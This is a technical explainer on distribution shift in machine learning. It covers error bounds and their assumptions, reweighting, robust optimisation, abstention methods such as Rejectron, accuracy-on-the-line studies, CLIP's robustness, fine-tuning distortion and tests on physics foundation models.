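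In a label shift, some answers become more common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Suppose the bank's machine misses 10% of forged notes and rejects 0.1% of genuine ones. Its overall error rate is about 0.2% if 1% of notes are forged, and about 2.1% if 20% are. A developer who knows the error rate for each answer can calculate the overall error rate for any mix, and here it can never exceed 10%, the rate for forged notes.

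In a concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. If the insurer stops covering flood damage, a model trained on the old policy will give customers wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Unlabelled questions can't reveal this, because customers may ask the same questions as before. Goldwasser and colleagues call this "label shift" and exclude it from their guarantees.

### Why a bound needs an assumption

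Suppose every note at head office is paper and every note at a new branch is plastic. The engineers have labelled paper notes and as many unlabelled plastic notes as they like. The plastic notes may be all genuine or all forged. The engineers' data look the same in both cases, so they would build the same machine. It would classify each plastic note correctly in one case and wrongly in the other, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more.

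Calculating a bound doesn't solve this problem. If the engineers' method returns an upper limit below 50%, that limit is false in at least one of the two cases. A method that fails with probability at most δ in each case therefore returns such a limit with probability at most 2δ. At 95% confidence, at least 90% of the time the engineers would get a limit of 50% or more, which guarantees nothing better than a coin toss.

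Both cases are covariate shifts, since each note has one right answer that never changes. Knowing that a shift is covariate is therefore not enough to bound the error. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study which assumptions about the two distributions are necessary for learning. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, cites their work for the conclusion that a useful guarantee needs some control over how the labels in training relate to those in use.

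### Assuming that the distributions are close

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. At the branch near the border, where worn notes make up 30% of notes instead of 1%, the distance is 0.29 if the other notes keep their relative proportions.

Write P for the training distribution and Q for the distribution in use, both over inputs together with their right answers. The rise in the average loss is the sum of (Q(x) − P(x)) × loss(x) over all x. Only cases that are more common in use can increase this sum. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, they add at most the total of Q(x) − P(x) over those cases, which is the total variation distance. So

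R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + TV(P, Q)

For the border branch this gives the exact error, 30%, because the notes the machine gets wrong are exactly the ones that became more common. For a cross-entropy loss capped at 13 nats, the distance is multiplied by 13, so a distance of 0.1 could add 1.3 nats.

The distance is less useful for text. Suppose one word makes up 1% of tokens in training and 2% in use, and nothing else changes. The distance between the distributions of single tokens is 0.01. For documents of 1,000 independent tokens it is about 0.8, because counting that word usually reveals where a document came from. The bound then allows an extra error of 80 percentage points, even if the word has no effect on the model's answers. Measuring the distance is also hard. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) note in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that even in simple cases, the number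 of samples needed to test whether two distributions are close grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a developer with plenty of labelled data from one source and few or no labels from the target. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives their bound in this form for a model ĥ fitted to n training examples:

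R_Q(ĥ) ≤ min R_P(h) + 2C√(VC/n) + E_P|f_P − f_Q| + TV(P, Q)

It holds with high probability, and its terms are:

- min R_P(h), the lowest error that any candidate achieves on the training distribution.
- 2C√(VC/n), the cost of learning from a finite sample, where VC is the VC dimension of the candidates and C is a constant.
- E_P|f_P − f_Q|, the average difference between the right answers in training and in use.
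- TV(P, Q), now the distance between the inputs alone.

The developer can't observe the difference between the right answers without labels from use.

A sharper version of the bound ignores changes in the inputs that don't affect any comparison between candidates:

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + disc + λ

The discrepancy, disc, compares h with every other candidate. It is the largest amount by which any candidate disagrees with h more often in use than in training, and estimating it requires no labels. The joint error, λ, is the lowest total of training error and error in use that a single candidate can achieve. The proof follows the candidate f* that achieves this total:

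1. As in the bound for surrogate models, h's error rate in use is at most f*'s error rate plus their rate of disagreement.
2. They disagree in use at most disc more often than in training.
3. When they disagree in training, at least one of them is wrong. Adding up the errors gives the bound.

Here λ is the unobservable term. Suppose the machine is perfect on paper notes and calls every plastic note genuine. If all the candidates do the same, disc is zero, and λ is zero if the plastic notes are genuine but 100% if they are forged. If another candidate agrees on paper notes but calls plastic ones forged, λ is zero whether the plastic notes are genuine or forged, but disc is 100%. Large networks are closer to the second situation because they are flexible enough to treat almost any recognisable kind of text differently, so disc can be nearly as large as the total variation distance.

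Developers can try to reduce the discrepancy by training a model whose internal features look the same in both places. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Han Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample where this fails even though the training error is small. Suppose half the notes at each office are forged, and the model gives genuine notes from head office the same features as forged notes from the branch, and vice versa. The features match perfectly, and the model can classify every note at head office correctly, but it then gets every note at the branch wrong. Matching the features has made disc small but λ large, and unlabelled data can't reveal the increase in λ.

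### Assuming that training covers what happens in use

If every input in use also occurs in training, and its right answer is unchanged, a developer can correct for the new mix by giving each training example the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). The weighted average of the training loss then estimates the loss in use:

R_Q(h) = E_P[ w(x) × loss(x) ]

Suppose pensioners send 1% of the insurer's test questions but 50% of the questions in use. Each of their questions gets a weight of 50, and each of the others a weight of about 0.505. The usual measure of how many unweighted examples a weighted sample is worth is n divided by the average squared weight. For 10,000 examples, this is

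10,000 / (0.01 × 50² + 0.99 × 0.505²) ≈ 396

so the 10,000 examples are worth only about 400. The sample is worth so little because half the estimate depends on about 100 questions from pensioners.

If the insurer estimates each group's error rate separately and averages the two, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 6.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 10,000 questions in the right proportions, the margin would be 1.2 points. Applying the inequality directly to weighted losses of up to 50 gives a useless margin of 61 points.

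Overlap also gives a bound without reweighting. If no input is more than Λ times as common in use as in training, the error in use is at most Λ times the training error. At the border branch, Λ is 30, which again gives the correct figure of 30%. But for text, Λ can be very large. If each token in a 1,000-token document is only 1% more probable in use, the whole document is about 21,000 times as probable.

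In practice, a developer can weight broad groups, such as languages or types of customer, but then has to assume that the questions within each group stay the same. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, without such shortcuts, the total sample required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under very strong assumptions, including that the correct rule is simple. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token texts. In some settings, though, most of the sample can be unlabelled inputs collected during use, which are often much cheaper than labels.

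### Assuming that the shift is on a list

A developer can specify in advance a set of distributions that the model might face and bound its worst risk over that set, instead of measuring a shift. Distributionally robust optimisation trains the model to minimise this worst-case risk.

The simplest set contains all mixtures of known groups. Suppose the insurer sells five kinds of policy and tests the model on 1,000 questions about each. Dividing δ among the five tests gives each a margin of 4.8 percentage points, with 95% confidence that all five upper limits hold. A mixture's error rate is an average of the group rates, so it can't exceed the largest of these limits, however the mix changes. This guarantee applies to a language model of any size, since it comes from repeating a held-out test for each group. It does not cover a sixth kind of policy or a change in the questions within a group.

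Training for the worst case can make a model worse on average. Suppose one model errs on 1% of motor questions and 9% of travel questions, while another errs on 6% of each. Robust optimisation selects the second because its worst error rate is lower. But if 90% of questions are about motor insurance, the first model has an overall error rate of 1.8% and the second 6%, so choosing the second makes sense only if the insurer has good reason to fear a sudden rise in travel questions.

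Other sets contain every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the training inputs must move to turn them into the inputs in use. If moving an input by one unit changes its loss by at most L, a shift of size ρ changes the average loss by at most Lρ. In the paper's method, the developer can either choose ρ or estimate it from samples with a stated confidence level.

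L is the main obstacle for deep networks, because the easiest way to bound it is to multiply together each layer's limit. If each of 12 layers can triple a distance, L could be as high as 531,441, and ρ would have to be below about one five-millionth to keep the added loss under 0.1. Choosing a distance for text is also difficult, because inserting "not" barely moves a sentence by most measures but can reverse the right answer.

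### Assuming that the causes stay the same

Even if a shift is large and unforeseen, some relationships may stay the same. Suppose the insurer wants to detect fraud in several regions, and claims with contradictory dates are fraudulent at the same rate in all of them, while the fraud rate among phone claims varies widely by region. If the relationship between dates and fraud also holds in a new region, a model that uses only the dates will have the same error rate there for each pattern of dates. Its total error may still change if contradictory dates are more common there.

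Invariant prediction aims to find such relationships by comparing several training environments and keeping only the features that predict the answer in the same way in all of them. In invariant risk minimisation, a well-known version for neural networks, a developer trains the network to produce features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

A misleading relationship can also stay the same across a few environments. With two regions and a dozen misleading features, some combination of those features will often predict fraud equally well in both. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proves a version of this. In its linear model, invariant risk minimization can fail to find the invariant features unless there are more training environments than dimensions of misleading features. For the non-linear case, the paper constructs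 a solution that nearly satisfies the training objective but behaves like an ordinary model on data sufficiently different from the training environments. A language model can pick up far more features than its developer can name environments.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested the idea in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) by comparing ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation and other specialised methods on a collection of image data sets. When carefully implemented and tuned, ordinary training roughly matched or beat the alternatives on average. They also stressed that a developer needs a rule for choosing a model's settings without looking at the new environment, since otherwise the test no longer represents unseen data. Their results give little reason to expect the specialised methods to do better in practice, though this doesn't refute the theory, because the training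 environments may not have met its assumptions.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) lists invariant learning among the methods for making foundation models generalise to new distributions, along with data augmentation, adversarial training and model ensembles. Using one of these methods does not by itself bound the error.

### Declining to answer on unfamiliar inputs

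In the two-case argument, the machine must classify every note. If it may pass some notes to a human, it can pass along all the plastic ones and make no mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues developed this idea into a guarantee that holds for any training distribution P and any deployment distribution Q.

Their method, Rejectron, needs labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from use:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
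2. Look for a rival that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the inputs from use.
3. Decline every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat with a new rival until there are none left, which takes at most 1/ε rounds.

This works because the correct rule is a possible rival. It agrees with h on the training examples, which h gets right. If h were still wrong on more than ε of the deployment inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs and the search would have continued. The method therefore needs a sample of deployment inputs before it decides which ones to decline. A dense cluster of slightly odd inputs, for instance, may look suspicious only as a group.

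With n labelled examples and n unlabelled inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier answers wrongly on at most 2ε* of inputs in use and declines at most ε* of inputs from the training distribution, where

ε* = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension of the candidates. For d = 10, a million of each kind of example and 95% confidence, ε* is 3.4%, so the limit on wrong answers is 6.8%. For a VC dimension of a billion, reducing ε* to 10% would take about 25 trillion labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones.

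Distribution shift can greatly increase the number of examples that any method needs. Without a shift, this number is roughly proportional to d/ε, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes require at least about d/ε² when P and Q differ.

The guarantee limits how often the classifier declines training inputs, because no fixed limit is possible for deployment inputs. If those are all unfamiliar, the classifier may have to decline them all. The share it declines in deployment exceeds the share it declines in training by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters, then tested it with capitals added. A simple version of their method, which doesn't use the training labels, mostly declined the capitals and was highly accurate on the rest.

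They warn that declining to classify some inputs can itself be unfair. A face classifier trained on light-skinned people might mostly decline to classify dark-skinned people, in which case the developer should collect more diverse data or not use machine learning at all.

The proof also assumes that some candidate gives the right answer everywhere. If the best candidate errs on 1% of examples in training and 1% in use, no method can guarantee that errors and refusals total less than √0.01, or 10%, up to a constant factor. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest known upper bound for noisy data. But if the best candidate errs on 1% of the training data and the classifier may decline 10% of training inputs, the paper's bound on wrong answers in use is still at least 20%.

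### Accepting or rejecting a whole data set

Searching for the best rival can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple classifiers. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan therefore proposed testable learning with distribution shift, in which the algorithm either accepts all the data from use or rejects all of it. With probability at least 1 − δ, two conditions must hold:

- If the algorithm accepts, its classifier's error in use is at most ε.
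- If the inputs in training and in use have the same distribution, the algorithm accepts.

The second condition prevents an algorithm from meeting the first by rejecting everything. It still allows the algorithm to reject a harmless shift, however small. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues also studied a stricter version in which the algorithm must accept inputs whose distribution is close to the training distribution.

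The main method compares the moments of the training and test inputs, which are the averages of each coordinate, of each product of two coordinates, and so on up to products of k. If they all match, the algorithm classifies with a polynomial fitted to the training labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same on both sets of inputs when enough moments match. The proof covers any rule that lies closely between two polynomials. However, the number of moments grows quickly. Up to k = 4, inputs with 100 coordinates have about 4.6 million moments, and the 768 internal features of GPT-2 Small have about 15 billion.

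If no rule is perfect, the guarantee again includes λ. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that no algorithm in their framework can remove this dependence. In the standard version, error in use is at most λ plus the lowest possible training error plus ε. If there has been no shift and the best rule errs on 5% of inputs, λ is 10% and the limit is about 15%.

Stavropoulos reduces it to about 10% by requiring a property called shift multiaccuracy. For every candidate f, the rate at which the classifier disagrees with f in use must exceed f's error rate in training by at most ε. This condition involves no labels from use, so an algorithm can aim for it directly. The error in use is then at most λ + ε, by the same argument that proves the sharper bound above. The classifier may have to choose some of its answers at random.

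The computation is still slow. For linear classifiers whose training inputs have d coordinates and follow a Gaussian distribution, Stavropoulos shows that the running time is at most about d^(1/ε²), where ε is the error. It is at least about d^(1/ε) for algorithms that rely only on averages over the data, which include many common methods. With 100 coordinates and an error of 0.1, these limits are 10^200 and 10^20 steps, ignoring constants in the exponents. If a linear rule is exactly right on both the training data and the new data, the earlier method of Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan takes only about d^(log(1/ε)) steps, or roughly 40,000 in the same example.

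These algorithms need to know something about the training distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without such knowledge, rejecting whole data sets is no easier computationally than declining individual inputs. An algorithm that rejects a data set has found a slight difference between the inputs in training and in use. Many such differences can be combined to divide the inputs into regions, and the learner then declines inputs in regions where inputs from use are far more common than training inputs. Even for linear classifiers, a fast algorithm would therefore solve a problem in learning logical formulas that has been open for decades. The paper also shows that a fast algorithm for linear classifiers does exist if the learner can ask for the right answers to inputs of its own choosing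 before it sees the data from use.

Progress has been faster when the training distribution is known. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues reduced the time needed to decline to classify individual inputs from exponential to polynomial in d for some classes. Their method repeatedly removes inputs that are suspiciously common compared with the training distribution, taking the classifier's answers into account.

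*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms for learning neural networks when the data change. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units and well-behaved bounded inputs, the running time is polynomial. For more general networks with t layers and k units in the first hidden layer, the running time contains a factor of about 2 to the power of k^1.5 × 2^(t−1)/ε. With three layers, 100 units and an error ε of 0.1, that exponent is 40,000 before constants. The algorithms train their own predictor, so they cannot certify an existing language model.

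A developer who can label inputs the model receives in use can bound the error much more easily. A thousand labelled questions drawn at random from the new distribution give the usual 3.9-point margin with no assumption about the training data, and that margin holds until the distribution changes again. The methods in the table are for developers who can't get those labels or who need a guarantee before the change.

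| Assumption | Guarantee it gives | Can data check it? | Computed for a large language model in the works above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No useful limit for entirely new inputs | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Training and use are close | Error rises by at most the total variation distance | Rarely for long texts; changes in the right answers need labels from use | No |
| One candidate works well in both places | Training error + discrepancy + λ | Discrepancy in principle; λ only with labels from use | No |
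| Training covers use, with unchanged answers | Reweighted error estimate, or at most Λ times the training error | Group shares, yes; ratios for whole texts, rarely; answers need labels | No, though weighting broad groups is feasible |
| The shift belongs to a stated set | Limit on the worst error in the set | Partly; data can't show that future shifts will stay in the set | No, though testing each group is feasible |
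| The causes of the answer act in the same way | Unchanged error for each value of the causal features | Only across the environments already observed | No |
| The correct rule is a candidate and doesn't change; the model may decline inputs | Few wrong answers in use and few refusals on training inputs | Unfamiliar inputs, yes; a changed rule, no | No |
| The same, with a known type of training distribution; the algorithm may reject all the data | Low error whenever it accepts | The algorithm tests the inputs; a changed rule needs labels | No; the results cover simple classifiers and small networks |

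## Judging whether broad pre-training protects against changed data

Every bound on the error after a distribution shift needs an assumption that data can rarely confirm. Many developers rely on pre-training instead, expecting a model trained on very broad data to stay accurate under changes that would make a model trained on narrower data fail. Experiments can test this expectation, but only for the changes researchers try.

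### Accuracy on old and new data

The usual experiment tests many models for the same task on two labelled sets, one from the training distribution and one from a changed distribution. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, did this with more than 3,000 models, mostly for recognising images. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the changed distribution against its accuracy on the training distribution, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line for many kinds of change.

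The line is clearest on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. For CIFAR-10 and a newer test set with the same ten categories, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. More training data from the same source, or longer training, moved models along the line without taking them off it. Distance-based bounds don't predict this pattern, because they only limit how far apart a model's two accuracies can be.

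Since both accuracies tend to rise together, a high score on new data may just reflect a better model overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined a model's effective robustness as its height above the line:

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

Here β is the accuracy on new data expected of an ordinary model with the same accuracy on old data. In the paper's example, one model falls from 80% on old data to 75% on new data, and another falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose ordinary models fall from 80% to 69% and from 90% to 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +6 points (75 − 69) and the second −4 (76 − 80). The second model is still better for someone who only cares about the new data, because its accuracy there is 76% rather than 75%.

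Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in a model's accuracy on new data when a developer applies a technique to it. A technique can do well on one measure and badly on the other. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but for one common type of network this training reduced accuracy on the new data by 8.5 points.

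In tests of 204 models for ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 kinds of object, most techniques intended to improve robustness did little to help with natural changes, such as a new set of photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, but size alone was not enough. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images, one scored 1.1 percentage points above the accuracy on changed data predicted from its accuracy on the original test, and the other scored 0.2 points below.

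### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise when each of two classes is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. On the probit scale, a linear classifier's accuracy is the distance from a cloud's centre to the classifier's boundary, divided by the cloud's spread σ. Suppose the shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, then moves the two centres a distance β in opposite directions along a random line. The first two changes multiply every classifier's probit accuracy by α/γ, which produces a straight line. The random move has little effect in many dimensions, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction that a classifier chose beforehand. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line is at most

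(β/γσ) × √( 2 ln(2/δ) / d )

For α/γ = 0.7, the line maps 90% accuracy to 81.5% and 99% to 94.8%. If β/γσ is 0.5 and there are 100 dimensions, the formula gives a range of about 78% to 85% for the model with 90% accuracy, with 95% confidence. With 100,000 dimensions, the range shrinks to about 0.1 points either side of 81.5%.

The proof requires the classifier to be independent of the direction of the shift. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose a much more harmful direction. Pre-training data that contain information about the coming shift can also break this independence, but in a way that helps the model.

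The linear relation between accuracy on old and new data already had exceptions in 2021. Models with 95% accuracy on old images of breast tissue scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. When plain random noise was added to the CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, which agrees with the theory.

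Later work found cases where the relationship reverses. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed on synthetic and real data that noisy training data combined with nuisance features (those irrelevant to the right answer) can make accuracy on old and new data negatively correlated. A model might use these features to fit the noise, which could reduce accuracy only slightly on the old data but a lot on new data where the features vary more.

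A developer therefore can't assume that raising a test score will also raise accuracy after the data changes. Fitting the line also requires labelled examples of the new data, which would be better used as a held-out test set. The line is more useful for studying which kinds of training make models robust.

### What made CLIP more robust

CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, scored well above the line that relates other models' accuracy on original and changed test sets. On ImageNetV2, a second test set collected in nearly the same way as the original ImageNet test set, most ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP models lost about 6.

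CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. It learned from 400 million images with captions instead of class labels, used written prompts to classify new images, and had a contrastive loss that rewarded it for giving an image and its caption similar features. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images alone, since training on random subsets only moved models along the line.

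To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some networks on the photographs with this text, using CLIP's method, and others on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both groups did about equally well on changed data, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting training with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

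They then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with almost no language. They used YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training produces robust models. They pre-trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose titles or descriptions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on changed data. CLIP training on all the images and captions gave 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness.

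Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would. For example, if a model guessed half its answers at random among 1,000 classes, its accuracy might fall from 80% to 40% on old data and from 70% to 35% on new data. This would halve the gap between old and new data but make the model much worse on both. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness.

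Fang and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the training images was the main cause. Their evidence against the captions is strong, because the images were the same in both groups. The evidence for diversity is less direct, because ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways and no experiment changed diversity alone. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treated the cause as unresolved, listing the loss, the training data and the captions as candidates.

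### How fine-tuning can lose robustness

Adapting a robust pre-trained model may make it less robust. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, with linear probing, which keeps the representation fixed and trains only the head.

A model with two inputs shows the problem. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and pre-training has found the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies this feature by v. x₂ is zero in all the examples for the new task.

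- Linear probing changes only v. It learns v = 1, which gives the right answer for every input, including those with x₂ above zero.
- Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until v × b₁ = 1. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is zero in every example. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends with b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The model now predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂.

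Both models fit the training distribution perfectly, but the fine-tuned one predicts 21% too low on inputs where only x₂ varies. Stopping early would not help, since v rises from zero and never exceeds 0.79. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove more generally that, in two-layer linear networks, fine-tuning's error on new inputs stays above a fixed limit throughout training if the pre-trained features are good enough and the new inputs vary in directions absent from the training examples. If the features are imperfect, however, fine-tuning usually does better on the training distribution, because it can correct them there.

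The remedy is to do linear probing first and then fine-tune from the head it finds. In the example, v is already 1 when fine-tuning starts, so the loss is zero and nothing changes. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works only for perfect features, when linear probing alone would have been enough. Their experiments on real images suggest that it works more widely:

| Method | Average accuracy on old data | Average accuracy on new data |
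|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The averages cover ten shifts, and three of them account for most of linear probing's advantage over fine-tuning. In one of the three, the models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Fine-tuning scored 55.5%, linear probing 79.7% and the two-stage method 80.7%. Fine-tuning beat linear probing, by 92.3% to 82.7%, where the new data closely resembled the old, as with a recreated CIFAR-10 test set. The two-stage method still did best there, with 93.5%.

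Measurements of the features only partly match the theory. On one animal data set, fine-tuning moved the features of old examples by an average of 0.0188 and those of new examples by 0.0167. The linear theory predicts a much larger difference, because in it fine-tuning doesn't change features in directions absent from the training examples. The two-stage method moved both sets of features about a twentieth as far, which fits the explanation that a good starting head protects the features.

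A held-out test on the old distribution would not detect the robustness lost through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would score about two points higher than linear probing on that test, on average, so the model with the better certified error would be the one that performs worse on changed data.

### New tasks and new inputs in a prompt

In-context learning avoids feature distortion because it leaves the parameters unchanged. It can still fail under distribution shift, and a change in the task can affect it differently from a change in the inputs.

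Suppose each prompt contains several numbers x with answers y = wx, and the model must infer w and apply it to a final number. During pre-training, every x is either 1 or −1. Two methods of finding w then work equally well:

- The averaging rule takes the average of x × y. A single layer of simplified attention can compute this.
- The dividing rule also divides by the average of x².

The average of x² is 1 in every pre-training prompt, so the two rules have exactly the same loss. Both also recover w in a new task, such as one where w is 300, a value never used in pre-training.

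If the example inputs change to 2 and −2, the rules no longer give the same estimate. With w = 3, each product x × y is 12, so the averaging rule estimates w as 12, while the dividing rule correctly gives 3. Adding more examples does not correct the averaging rule's estimate. If instead only the final input changes to 2, both rules correctly predict 6.

New tasks can also cause errors when the answers contain noise, but these errors shrink with more examples. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the pre-training values of w follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the best rule for pre-training multiplies the average by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of examples. This pulls estimates towards 0, the pre-training mean. For an unusual task with w = 10, nine examples give an average estimate of 9, and 99 examples give 9.9. Neither rule would help with a different kind of task, such as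 y = x³, on inputs of other sizes.

More varied pre-training could rule out the averaging rule. If some prompts used inputs of size 1 and others of size 2, that rule would have a high loss, and a model that learned the dividing rule would also succeed on inputs of size 5. But a model could reach the same low loss by learning two special cases, dividing by 1 for small inputs and by 4 for larger ones, and it would then fail on inputs of size 5. Nobody can tell from the pre-training loss whether a model has learned the dividing rule or the two special cases.

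### Robust features or fewer new inputs

Researchers explain the success of broad pre-training in two ways, which correspond to these two models. Diverse data may lead a model to learn features that remain useful on inputs unlike its training data, or they may include more of the inputs it later receives, so that fewer of them are new.

In his thesis, *Foundation models for robust machine learning*, Kumar (2023) argues that pre-training on diverse unlabelled data, such as satellite images from around the world, produces transferable features that improve accuracy even in places where the developer has no labels. He also argues that pre-training can do this without making the features of different places look alike, which was the aim of the invariant representations that Han Zhao and colleagues criticised.

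The satellite example also supports the familiarity explanation, because the model was pre-trained on unlabelled images from those places. Kumar and colleagues' theory of fine-tuning has the same ambiguity. It assumes good features for both old and new inputs, and they suggest that pre-training could produce these if it covered both. The features would then be robust to a change in the labelled data, but pre-training would already have included inputs like the new ones. The same question applies to CLIP, because its 400 million training images from the web probably include many sketches and artworks like those in the tests.

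We can't tell the explanations apart by measuring effective robustness. Suppose a language model answers 90% of familiar questions correctly and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 80% of an old test and 50% of a new one are familiar, the model scores 84% and 75%. Pre-training on more text might make 80% of the new test familiar too, and the model would then score 84% on both. It would appear to have become fully robust, although it still gets only 60% of unfamiliar questions right.

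A fair test would report the two groups separately, but with language models it is hard to tell which group a question belongs to. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that developers often don't disclose their pre-training data, and that models are trained in several stages on different data. A coding request in an unusual format may be familiar from pre-training but unlike any of the instruction-and-answer examples used later. They therefore define data as "new" to a particular stage if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution. This also helps in choosing a remedy, because a model that fails on the coding request may know how to write the code but not recognise what the user wants. Applying the definition requires a threshold for "unlikely" and a representative sample of each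 stage's data, and outsiders often lack the sample.

Miller and colleagues found mixed results. Image networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the ordinary line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but followed a different line for animal photographs from automatic cameras in new locations. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles may have helped with the animal photographs but not with the satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. If so, pre-training helps when its data vary in the same way as the later data. That is compatible with robust features, but gives no reason to expect protection against every kind of change.

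### A test on physics models

Simulated physics makes it easier to control which inputs are new. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that forecast how something physical, such as a wave or the concentration of a chemical, changes over time and space. They used eight equations and five model designs. For each design, they trained one version from scratch and fine-tuned pre-trained models of three sizes.

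For each equation, they varied the speed of change between frames and the complexity of the starting state. Five levels of each gave 25 conditions. Training covered only three of these: slow and simple, medium on both, and fast and complex. Six more combined the training levels in new ways, and the other 16 had at least one level outside the training range. The models received five frames and predicted the next ten.

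Unfamiliar speeds were the hardest. With balanced training data, the average relative error was 0.225 in the three familiar conditions, 0.428 when only the speed was outside the training range, and 0.287 when only the starting state was. Chu and colleagues also divided each model's error in an unfamiliar condition by its error in the familiar ones. For unfamiliar speeds, this ratio had a median of 1.9 and a mean of 4.8. The mean is much higher because the ratio becomes very large when a model is almost perfect in familiar conditions.

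If pre-training had produced generally useful features, it should have helped with most equations. Chu and colleagues compared pre-trained models with models of the same size trained from scratch, across all 25 conditions. Pre-training made the error worse in 15 of the 40 combinations of design and equation. It increased the error by 2.3% on average, but without one combination in which the error tripled, it would have reduced the error by about 2.7%. The benefit was therefore small and unreliable, but pre-training was not clearly harmful.

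The ratios also rose with pre-training and size. In conditions with unfamiliar speeds, the average ratio was 3.24 for models trained from scratch, 4.22 for small pre-trained models and 6.28 for large ones. Chu and colleagues explain that pre-training and size often reduced errors more in familiar conditions than in unfamiliar ones. The higher ratios therefore suggest that much of the larger models' improvement was specific to what they had seen, not that their forecasts were worse.

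The most direct evidence for the familiarity explanation comes from changing the training mixture while keeping its total size the same, which improved performance near the added data and worsened it near the data they replaced. Compared with balanced data, a mixture with more fast, complex examples reduced the error by 9.5% in the fast, complex condition and by 5.8% when the speed went beyond the training range. It increased the error by 7.6% in the slow, simple condition, which had fewer examples, and by 8.0% for slow changes from even simpler starting states.

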